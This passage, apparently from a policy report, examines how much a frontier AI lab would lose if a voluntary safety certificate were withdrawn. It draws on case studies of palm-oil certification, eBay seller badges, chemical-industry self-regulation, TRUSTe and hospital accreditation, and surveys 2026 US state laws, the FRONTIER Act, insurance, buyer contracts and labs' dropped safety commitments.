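On this evidence, the lasting cost was moderate. Suppose a frontier lab also lost 2% of its sales for a year. With sales of $20 billion and a profit of 50 cents on each extra dollar of sales, as in the earlier example, it would lose $200 million in profit. If a breach had a one-in-five chance of causing that loss a year later, the expected cost today would be about $36 million. That might deter a lab from skipping some tests, but probably not from releasing an important model a month early.

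### What changed in Ketapang

The suspension changed what IOI did on the land. In its *Joint-Statement on Closure of the Ketapang Complaint*, issued with Aidenvironment in December 2016, IOI agreed to abandon 434 hectares that one subsidiary had cleared and planted inside a state forest. It had already abandoned another 1,204 hectares of the overlap with the forest in 2011. It also promised that for one planting cycle it would not sell oil from the affected areas as certified, even after those areas had earned a certificate. The palms would stay unless the Indonesian government ordered their removal.

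IOI also made wider promises in a new policy against deforestation and planting on peat, which it published in August 2016 and tightened twice in 2017. In April 2017 Greenpeace, which had campaigned against the company, said IOI had made a lot of progress and begun to take meaningful action. RSPO closed the complaint in September 2018.

The best evidence on whether IOI kept these promises comes from Proforest's *Verification of the Implementation of Sustainability Commitments*, based on work between May 2018 and January 2019. Proforest, a non-profit that IOI had appointed, interviewed more than 40 IOI staff and visited estates in Malaysia. It found significant progress on working conditions and on peatland management in Ketapang, although it relied on interviews and documents for Ketapang and did not inspect the land. Much of the work was still unfinished two and a half years after IOI regained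 its certificate. Proforest found that IOI had no programme for checking its indirect suppliers, which ran most of the mills that supplied it, and that records of protected areas were incomplete and sometimes contradictory.

The case is less encouraging about deterrence. At IOI's average yield and prices for 2017, the 434 hectares would have produced palm oil worth about RM5.5 million a year, less than a tenth of the premium IOI lost when RSPO suspended it. The complaint covered other land too, but IOI plainly had more to lose than to gain. It broke the rules anyway, despite an earlier suspension. Perhaps its managers thought nobody would act on a complaint, or perhaps the local subsidiaries made the decision without considering the group's customers. A lab's product team could make the same mistake. In the compliance condition, a large b would not have deterred IOI if it believed p was close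 to zero.

Moody's summarized the incentive fairly in 2018. It did not expect better standards to raise IOI's earnings immediately, but thought they reduced the risk of losing customers over another complaint, according to Borneo Post's *IOI Corp's RSPO Complaint Closure is Credit Positive* (2018).

### Sellers who lost a badge on eBay

IOI is a single company, and its case combines the effect of the certificate with that of the campaigns. Online marketplaces offer thousands of cases. eBay, for example, awards a badge to sellers with good service records, shows it to buyers next to the product and removes it when a seller no longer qualifies.

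Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, studied the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's UK site. They compared groups of nearly identical listings in which the seller's status differed. This is much more reliable than comparing all badged sellers with all others, because badged sellers may offer better products or write better descriptions. The badge increased demand, especially where few other sellers had one and where competition was strong. It also helped sellers with short track records more than established ones, which fits the earlier evidence that labels help most where trust is low.

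Extra holders made the eBay badge worth less, whereas in the earlier example of five labs each extra holder made the certificate worth more. Both can be true, because every eBay buyer sees the same badge however many sellers in a category hold it, so an extra holder doesn't make it better known. An AI certificate that few buyers have heard of might gain value from its first few holders, then lose value as more labs get it. Still, the eBay result weakens the case for expecting a certificate held by every frontier lab to be worth much to any of them.

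A second group of studies looks at what happened when eBay made its badge harder to get and many sellers lost it at once. More sellers lost the badge in some product categories than in others, so *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) could compare the changes across hundreds of categories. An earlier version of the work, *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019), found that more new sellers entered the market after the change, especially in the categories where the most sellers had lost the badge. The newcomers included more very good and more very bad sellers than before.

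A likely explanation is that the badge became more valuable to the best sellers because fewer rivals had it. Not having a badge also became less of a bad sign, even for bad sellers, because many decent sellers no longer had one either. If an AI certifier raised its standard and four labs out of five lost their certificates, buyers would probably not blame any one of the four very much.

Hui and colleagues report in a 2018 draft that some existing sellers improved their service to keep the badge, and that overall quality rose slightly. Sellers close to the new threshold had the strongest reason to try, since a small improvement could save their badge. A lab far below a standard lacks that incentive because a small improvement would not save its certificate.

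eBay also has an advantage that no AI certifier has. It controls the page on which the sale takes place, so a buyer can see a seller's current status without looking for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose something similar for AI agents. Under their proposal, an agent would carry certificates that the issuer could revoke, and other agents or websites could receive a warning before dealing with an uncertified one, much as web browsers flag sites without a secure connection. A withdrawal would then cost the agent's owner business at once, even from customers who had never heard of the certifier.

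### Why ISO withdrawals leave so little evidence

ISO/IEC 42001 most closely resembles ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. Researchers know little about what losing a certificate under either of these two standards costs, even though more than a million organisations hold one.

The usual method would be an event study, which measures how far a company's share price moved, beyond what the rest of the market would predict, when investors learned some news. The comparison between IOI and the plantation index was a very small example. But the method needs a date, and a certifier under the ISO rules need not announce a withdrawal. Most certificate holders are private companies without a share price. Among listed firms, a certificate often covers one factory out of dozens, so outsiders may not notice its loss.

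Research on these standards has therefore concentrated on what firms gain by getting certified. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005), for example, compares certified US manufacturers with similar uncertified ones. Three years after certification, the certified firms were doing significantly better financially. But losing the certificate might not reverse that gain, since a firm would keep any savings from running its factories better. Better-run firms may also be more likely to seek certification.

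The lack of evidence is a reason to doubt that listed companies regularly lose large contracts when their ISO certificates are withdrawn. If they did, some would have had to explain the losses to their shareholders, as IOI did.

### Chemical companies that could not be expelled

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in the chemical industry collapsed. The main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt. For more than a decade afterward, the program had no outside auditors, and the association relied on pressure from other members instead of expelling firms that ignored the codes.

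King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to compare member companies' plants with other chemical plants, covering thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996. Members started out polluting more than non-members for their size and type of business, and then improved more slowly.

The main weakness is that firms chose whether to join. Companies with dirty plants may have joined because they needed a better reputation, and their plants may have been harder to clean up. Slow progress would then reflect the kind of firm that joined rather than the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used data from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for this statistically. They still found that Responsible Care plants raised their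 toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same pair found a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that the programme had cut their likelihood by about two-thirds. Members may have followed the parts of the code that also protected themselves, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If labs did the same, they would work harder to stop thieves from copying their models than to stop customers from using the models to harm other people.

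In the 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, so members now had a certificate to lose. The pollution studies can't show whether this requirement reduced members' pollution, because King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001. Like ISO/IEC 42001 audits, the new audits examined management systems, so a plant could pass without meeting any particular limit on pollution.

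### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to show that they handled personal data properly. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked a large list of popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it (5.4% compared with 2.5%).

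Edelman's explanation is that honest, well-known sites gained little from the seal, while dubious ones gained a lot and could get it without much checking. Members of BBBOnLine, a competing seal with stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Sites that wanted a seal could forum-shop by choosing the easier one.

SiteAdvisor's ratings measured something slightly different from what TRUSTe certified. A site could follow its privacy policy exactly and still send its users too much email. The comparison shows which sites applied and which of them TRUSTe accepted, which is what a buyer who relies on a seal needs to know. It can't show whether the seal made any site behave worse.

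In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had said that it rechecked every certified site each year, but according to the FTC it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. A site that TRUSTe never rechecked was unlikely to lose its seal. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. It stayed in business and later changed its name to TrustArc.

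This case weakens the argument that fear of scandal keeps certifiers honest. The failures went on for about seven years before the government acted, and the payment came to less than $200 for each missed check. The FTC could also prove its case easily, because TRUSTe had promised to check at a specific frequency. It would be harder to prove a case against an AI certifier that promised only an "appropriate" review.

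### Accredited hospitals and their patients

Most US hospitals pay a private body to inspect and accredit them. The largest is the Joint Commission. To be paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, a hospital must meet federal safety conditions, and accreditation counts as proof that it does. A hospital without accreditation can have a state agency inspect it instead.

*Association Between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on state inspections, using the records of more than four million Medicare patients treated for common conditions.

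| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The difference in deaths was not statistically significant at the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The difference in readmissions was significant but small. Patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors.

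Hospitals choose between private and state inspection, and those that choose state inspection tend to be smaller and more rural. The researchers adjusted for such differences but may have missed some. The study also compares two kinds of inspection, so it provides little evidence about how hospitals would behave if nobody inspected them, and the state inspectors may have been as good as the private ones.

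Accreditors seldom take accreditation away. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that the Joint Commission had done so in only about 1% of the cases where government inspectors found in 2014 that a hospital was violating Medicare's conditions. Even a hospital that lost its accreditation could keep its Medicare income, which is large, by passing a state inspection instead.

### The conditions that made a loss expensive

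Selection distorts all three comparisons, though not always in the same direction. Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms and TRUSTe attracted worse websites, while accredited hospitals were mostly larger ones. It is hard to guess which frontier labs would join a voluntary scheme first. A lab might apply to show off safety work it is proud of, or to repair its reputation after an embarrassing accident.

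The cases do show more clearly why IOI's loss hurt while others would have cost little.

| Condition | Where a loss was costly | Where a loss was cheap or rare | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large buyers have made pledges of their own | IOI: Unilever, Mars and others had promised to avoid deforestation | TRUSTe: millions of web users, each with little influence | Partly: large buyers exist, but few have made such pledges |
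| Buyers can switch easily | IOI and eBay: other sellers offered nearly the same product | Hospitals: patients often have few nearby | Partly: rival models exist, but switching takes work |
| Everyone hears about the loss | IOI: RSPO notified all its members. eBay: the badge vanishes from the page | ISO 9001 and 14001: certifiers need not announce it | No, under ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The law or a payment depends on the certificate | IOI: it lost the premium for certified oil at once | Hospitals: a state inspection is enough for Medicare | Rarely so far |

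Frontier labs sell to large companies and governments, which could act as Unilever did. But Unilever already had a written policy that a suspended supplier broke, and campaigners were ready to embarrass it if it ignored the policy. A bank that buys an AI model may have strict rules on data protection but none on whether the model could help someone build a weapon, in which case it would have no rule to enforce when the lab lost its certificate.

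Companies can switch AI models, but more slowly than they can switch palm oil suppliers. Kellogg replaced two-thirds of what it bought from IOI within about three months because palm oil from another grower does the same job. A company that changes its AI model has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and accept worse results on some tasks. Companies that already use several labs' models could switch much faster.

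Publicity would be the easiest condition to create, since a certifier could start publishing its withdrawals immediately. RSPO also sent its members guidance on what the suspension meant for their own products, so every buyer had to consider the matter.

IOI's case also depended on Aidenvironment, a group outside the certificate system, which found the breach and pursued the complaint for a year. It could find the breach because cleared forest is visible from the ground and from the air. Nobody outside a lab can see that it has skipped a safety test, so a certifier of frontier labs would need either lab employees who are willing to report breaches and legally protected when they do, or auditors with enough access to find breaches themselves.

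## What laws, insurers and buyers attach to a certificate

IOI lost its premium for certified palm oil on the day its certificate was suspended, because buyers paid the premium only while the certificate was valid. Few laws or contracts attach such direct consequences to an AI safety certificate. California and Connecticut have passed laws on private verification of AI, but they take effect in January 2027 and October 2027, respectively. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would make outside audits compulsory. So in December 2026, what a lab would lose depends mostly on its contracts with customers and insurers.

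### How California's SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813, as amended in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models, according to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The state's attorney general would have approved each body for three years at a time. A developer sued over an injury or damaged property would have had a defence to liability if the model was certified when the injury happened.

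The certifying bodies also had to decertify any model that stopped meeting their requirements. Once a model was decertified, the lab would have lost its defence against claims for any later injury. This penalty would have worked even if no customer heard about the withdrawal, because an injured person's lawyer would have had a strong reason to check whether the model was still certified.

An amendment reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later rewrite removed both the presumption and the duty to decertify. By June 2026 the bill proposed a state commission that would write two voluntary standards, one for meeting the legal minimum and one for going well beyond it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a shorter law on 9 September, without the commission or the standards.

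The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps one sentence about lawsuits. If someone claims an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An invented example shows roughly how much of the deterrent disappeared. Suppose a lab faces injury claims worth $400 million a year and, without a certificate, would lose half of them, or $200 million. The last column uses the earlier assumptions (d = 0.9, p = 0.2 and a permanent loss) and counts no other benefit.

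| Benefit in court | Share of claims the lab loses | Value per year | Highest compliance cost it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 0% | $200 million | $129 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 30% | $80 million | $51 million |
| Relevant evidence | 45% | $20 million | $13 million |

The last row may be too generous. The sentence in the signed law concerns whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed. A lab that failed could still say it had hired an auditor, though the other side would then ask what the auditor found.

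An audit also leaves written findings. If it records a fault that later injures someone, the victim's lawyers can use the report to argue that the lab knew about the fault. A lab might have accepted that risk in return for the complete defence in the original draft, but a lab with something to hide may prefer not to commission an audit for only a modest advantage in court. However, failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself create liability.

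### A law about verifiers

The signed law mostly regulates IVOs, the private assessors. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide how an assessor qualifies and how the state can suspend or end its status. The grounds the agency must consider include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

No equivalent procedure exists for developers. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and the agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. A lab therefore has no state approval to lose. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

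The public also might not learn that a lab had failed. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to include the results of its audits or name the developers that fell short. The law has no rule on what happens to a lab's past audits if the state removes the IVO that carried them out.

An IVO could still issue its own certificate and withdraw it for cause. Buyers might take that certificate more seriously because the state had approved the IVO. But any penalty for losing it would have to come from those buyers, and California might not approve any IVO before 2028.

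### Connecticut's time-limited benefit

Connecticut's verification pilot gives developers a clearer benefit. The legislature put the pilot in SB 5, a broad AI law, then replaced that section with a similar one in a consumer-protection act, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains. The pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

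If a private person sues over an injury or property damage caused by a verified model, the developer can tell the court about the verification. The harm must fall within the risks that the state approved the verifier to assess. A verification that covered leaked medical data would not help in a case about a cyberattack on a factory. The developer cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. The act does not specify how much weight courts should give it.

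A developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly or wilfully, misled the verifier about something important, or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The act's wording is awkward, but the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) interprets nearly the same rule in SB 5 to mean that the developer can no longer use the evidence.

The rule on corrections could matter more than formal withdrawal. Suppose a verifier tells a lab to fix a safeguard, the lab ignores it, and the verifier does nothing because it wants to keep its client. The safeguard later fails and someone is hurt. If the victim's lawyers find the verifier's written request, the lab cannot rely on its verification, even though nobody withdrew it. In the compliance condition, the chance of losing the benefit would no longer depend entirely on the verifier's willingness to act.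 But a lenient verifier could still protect its client by never requesting the correction in writing.

The act also closes a gap in the rules for ISO/IEC 42001, which let a lab decide whether a new model is worth reporting. Verifiers in the pilot must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment setting. They must also have procedures for suspending and revoking verification, and must require developers to take part in a way that is "transparent to the public". A public list of suspensions would fit that wording, but the act does not require one.

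The benefit is small because only one state offers it, and only for three and a half years. A developer's incentive to comply also shrinks as the pilot nears its end. In the earlier table, a certificate had to be worth more than twice as much to keep a developer compliant when losing it lasted one year instead of three. An extension would help if developers expected it early enough. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, partly on how many companies took part.

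SB 5 may do more to expose breaches. It protects employees of frontier labs who report a serious danger to the public, and from January 2027 the largest labs must let staff who work on such risks report them anonymously inside the company. A certifier of AI labs would probably need such informants, as discussed in the previous section. But according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the penalty for breaking these rules is at most $1,000 per violation, and the protection covers reports of catastrophic danger or illegal conduct, so an employee who reported a skipped internal audit might not qualify.

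### The FRONTIER Act would remove the choice

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would take away a lab's option of leaving. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and would have two tiers, based on what a company earned and spent over the past three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Outside check |
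|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also an assessment by a federally licensed IVO |

The lower-tier audit resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in checking a company against its own rules. The upper-tier audit is harder because, under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the IVO must assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that is useful enough could pass this test despite being considerably dangerous.

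The bill also gives the IVO a reason to report the problems it finds. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that stays silent to please a client therefore risks its whole business. This is close to Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, which penalises a regulator for what it misses.

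If federal audits became compulsory, a lab that already held a voluntary certificate might spend less on passing one because it would already have collected much of the evidence. But customers might stop asking for the certificate once every large lab had a federal audit.

The bill has made little progress since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its future depends partly on whether it would override state laws. The original text would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Bills that Congress has not passed expire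 when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Promises that a law makes binding

If a lab promises in its safety framework to keep a voluntary certificate, keeping it can become close to a legal duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, describe in it how they use national and international standards, and comply with it.

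If a lab promises in its framework to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the certifier withdraws it, the lab would be breaking its own framework, and the attorney general could argue that it was breaking the law. The lab can easily avoid this by leaving the certificate out of the framework or removing the promise before an audit goes badly. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar changes if the developer published a justification within 30 days, which would at least tell the public that the lab had dropped the promise.

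The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on every provider of general-purpose AI models. A provider that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice can rely on it to show that it meets these duties, while other providers have to show this in some other way. The European Commission has said that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

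The fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a lab with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If following the code cut that fine by a quarter, the lab would save $150 million, but only if it were fined. If the chance of a fine is 2% a year, the expected saving is $3 million a year. Fewer requests for documents may matter more to a lab than the smaller fine.

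Signing the code does not give a lab a certificate, since no outside body issues or withdraws one. But signatories are less tempted to leave, because most of the work is compulsory anyway and leaving saves little. A higher legal minimum has the same effect in Shapiro's model.

### Insurance cover and its exclusions

A company that lost its AIUC-1 certificate could also lose the insurance that AIUC ties to it. But that certificate covers AI agents, while a frontier lab's largest risks come from the underlying model.

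Other insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. If an insurer applies the exclusion to every customer, a certified lab has no insurance advantage to lose. As CSIS described, insurers often cannot see a customer's safeguards. A trusted certificate could help with that, but insurers would first have to believe that certified labs would have fewer claims.

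If a lab's insurer did reward certification, losing the certificate would usually raise the lab's premium only at renewal, up to a year later, because insurers can rarely cancel a policy partway through. The increase might be small compared with the profit lost from lower sales. A 20% increase on a $25 million annual premium would be $5 million, while losing 2% of sales in the earlier example would cost the lab $200 million in profit.

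Lying to an insurer could cost far more. If a lab falsely stated on its application that it held a valid certificate, the insurer might be able to refuse a claim or cancel the policy from the start. The lab would then have to pay for an accident it thought was insured. This gives a lab a strong reason to tell its insurer about a withdrawal, even though the certifier will not do so unprompted.

### What buyers write into contracts

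Governments could make a certificate valuable by refusing to buy from labs without one. Connecticut's SB 5 comes close to this but does not require a certificate. State agencies may buy an AI system only if its use complies with standards set by two state departments. They must also assess the system's likely effects and publish the assessment at least 60 days before using it. The departments could probably add a certificate requirement to their standards without a new law.

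Companies can act faster because they write their own terms. Bright Defense, which has an interest in selling compliance services, says the ISO/IEC 42001 standard is becoming a requirement for vendors. These contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many of a frontier lab's customers ask for the certificate.

The wording of a contract determines what the lab loses:

- If the contract asks only for a certificate at signing, a later withdrawal costs the lab nothing until renewal.
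- If the lab must keep the certificate throughout, a withdrawal is a breach, though the customer will often have to give it time to recover before leaving.
- If the contract accepts "ISO/IEC 42001 or equivalent", the lab can offer another certificate, perhaps from a more lenient certifier.
- If the lab must report any change in its status, the customer learns of a withdrawal without having to ask.

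Suppose 5% of a lab's $20 billion in sales comes from contracts that require the certificate, and a fifth of those customers leave after a withdrawal. The lab loses $200 million in sales, or 1% of the total, and $100 million in profit. That loss is enough to justify the same $64 million a year in compliance costs as in the earlier example. Losing a single large government contract as well could double the loss, so a lab's few biggest customers have far more influence than the rest.

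Customers can also choose not to enforce their own terms, and a customer for whom switching is expensive may use the withdrawal of a certificate to negotiate a discount. The lab still pays for the breach, but less than it would if the customer enforced the contract.

### Telling investors and advertising honestly

A company that sells shares to the US public must describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus and then keep investors informed through regular reports. These rules could give a withdrawal the publicity it lacks under ISO/IEC 42001, since IOI had to explain its suspension to shareholders.

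But the duty to disclose depends on materiality, which is roughly whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. US rules do not list losing a certificate among the events that a company must report within days. A lab would have to report the loss if it ended a major contract or made an earlier statement misleading. Losing $100 million might be too small to mention for a company with $20 billion in sales, and would matter even less to a company like Google, which sells many other products.

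A lab with no publicly traded shares does not have to file these reports. It still cannot legally mislead investors who buy its shares privately, and a large investor can ask about certificates before paying. Losing a certificate would cost the lab more in the few months around a planned share sale, because its lawyers would have to decide what to tell buyers while the price was being set.

Laws against deception apply to a lab that keeps advertising a certificate it no longer holds. The Federal Trade Commission can act against false claims to customers, as it did against TRUSTe, and state authorities have similar powers. Competitors can also sue over false advertising, and a certified rival would have a reason to sue and enough money to do so.

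These laws punish a lab for falsely claiming to hold a certificate, so a lab that loses one can avoid the penalty by removing the logo. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company breaks the order. The threat is therefore modest, but it strengthens every other consequence of losing a certificate, because customers who check the lab's website should no longer find the certificate there.

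A harder case is a lab that secretly breaches the standard while holding a valid certificate, because its claim to be certified is literally true. A regulator could argue that customers took the claim to mean the lab was following the standard, but the regulator would first have to prove the breach, and the lab would hold the evidence.

### The threat of harder rules

Industries sometimes regulate themselves to avoid government regulation. If a voluntary certification scheme fails publicly, legislators may decide that labs need binding rules, so a lab that fears those rules has a reason to protect the scheme.

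The labs share the damage, which weakens this incentive. Suppose binding rules would cost each of five labs $500 million, and one lab losing its certificate raises the chance of such rules by two percentage points. That lab's expected cost is $10 million, and the other four labs' combined expected cost is $40 million. The four have good reason to press the fifth to comply, but the fifth may consider only its own $10 million when deciding whether to comply.

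The threat also has little force if the labs want the rules. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and a power to block dangerous releases. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the essay and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires yearly outside audits of large developers. A lab that already pays for careful testing may welcome a law that makes its rivals pay for it too.

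Illinois's bill would also make failure more visible than a voluntary certificate does. Developers would have to publish a summary of each audit, and state officials could see the full report, including any major departures from the law's requirements. The legislature had passed the bill by the end of May, and the governor had signalled he would sign it.

For years, labs had little reason to fear that California would require audits. Legislators removed compulsory audits from several AI bills before passing them, and by July 2026 the state had enacted none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Trade groups had argued that AI auditing hardly existed as a profession. In September the state adopted its first AI auditing laws, which should make the next threat of compulsory audits more believable.

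The November elections made binding federal rules more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and now hold 30 governorships. Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he also wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a lab to slow or shut down a system. A lab that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, ten days of penalties would cost $200 million, as much as losing 2% of a year's sales in the earlier example.

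The White House can still stop much of this. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but the law firm thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the administration told the leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it then died in the Senate.

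The incentive is strongest when it is uncertain whether binding rules will come and legislators are watching how labs behave. If labs believe that the rules are coming regardless, or that the president will block them, they have no reason to expect that keeping a certificate will affect the outcome.

### From voluntary review to a condition of sale

The threat of losing a certificate works better when a lab's voluntary record will count later. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews of frontier models. Passing its review could later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

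If labs took that second stage seriously, the body could deter them before it had any legal power. Suppose a lab sells $10 billion a year in the United States at the same 50% margin. A one-month delay in approval would cost it about $417 million in profit. If the lab saw a 10% chance that reviews would become compulsory and that a past failure would delay it by a month, the expected cost would be about $42 million. This is more than a lab would lose today through most of the legal channels. But the deterrent depends on the body keeping old results and treating them as relevant, and labs could reasonably expect those results not to count once a new law took effect.

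The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. It asks companies to use outside assessors but does not define who qualifies, so a lab could hire a friendly one, and it sets no penalty for failing an assessment. The accord could become more useful if the government named the assessors it would accept or bought AI only from companies that passed.

### What a lab would forfeit

The table shows the situation at the start of December 2026. "How certain" means how certain it is that withdrawing the certificate would lead to the loss at all.

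| Channel | What the lab loses | How soon | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury lawsuits in California | Perhaps some helpful evidence; no legal defence | The law starts in January 2027, and approved verifiers may not exist until 2028 | Low |
| Injury lawsuits in Connecticut | The right to cite its verification, for harms the verification covers | From October 2027, at trial | Fairly high for verified models, but the weight in court is unknown |
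| FRONTIER Act | Nothing yet | Only if Congress passes it | Very low at present |
| Published safety framework | Legal compliance, if the lab promised to keep the certificate | When the breach becomes known | Low, since the lab can leave the promise out |
| EU code of practice | Nothing directly, since the code requires no certificate | Not applicable | Very low |
| Insurance tied to a certificate | Cover or a lower premium | Usually at renewal | High under AIUC's cover, low elsewhere |
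| Government purchasing | Eligibility, if a tender requires the certificate | At the next tender | Low so far |
| Company contracts | Sales, or a discount to keep the customer | After a period to recover, or at renewal | Moderate, depending on the wording |
| Reports to investors | Confidence, and possibly a lower share price | At the next report or share sale | Low unless a major contract ends |
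| Advertising law | The right to display the certificate | At once | High, but the penalty follows only if the lab keeps advertising it |
| Threat of binding rules | A share of the cost that all labs would bear | Years | Low for any one withdrawal |
| Hassabis's standards body | Possibly faster access to the US market | Only after reviews become compulsory | Speculative |
| White House accord | Nothing specified | Not applicable | Very low |

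## The record of AI labs that broke, dropped or refused safety commitments

No frontier lab seems to have lost a safety certificate yet, so the closest evidence is the record of labs that dropped, broke or refused other safety commitments. The comparison is loose because nobody outside the labs was responsible for ruling on those commitments. When a lab fell short, its customers had to judge for themselves how much it mattered.

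### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

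Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic's models in February did not yet require outside review.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive, who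 told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, takes the executive's view and argues that competition left Anthropic no choice. He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release. In the earlier model, this competition raises c, the cost of compliance. Anthropic's first reason would also be a problem for a certifier, which could hardly withdraw a certificate because an AI model had crossed a threshold that nobody could locate.

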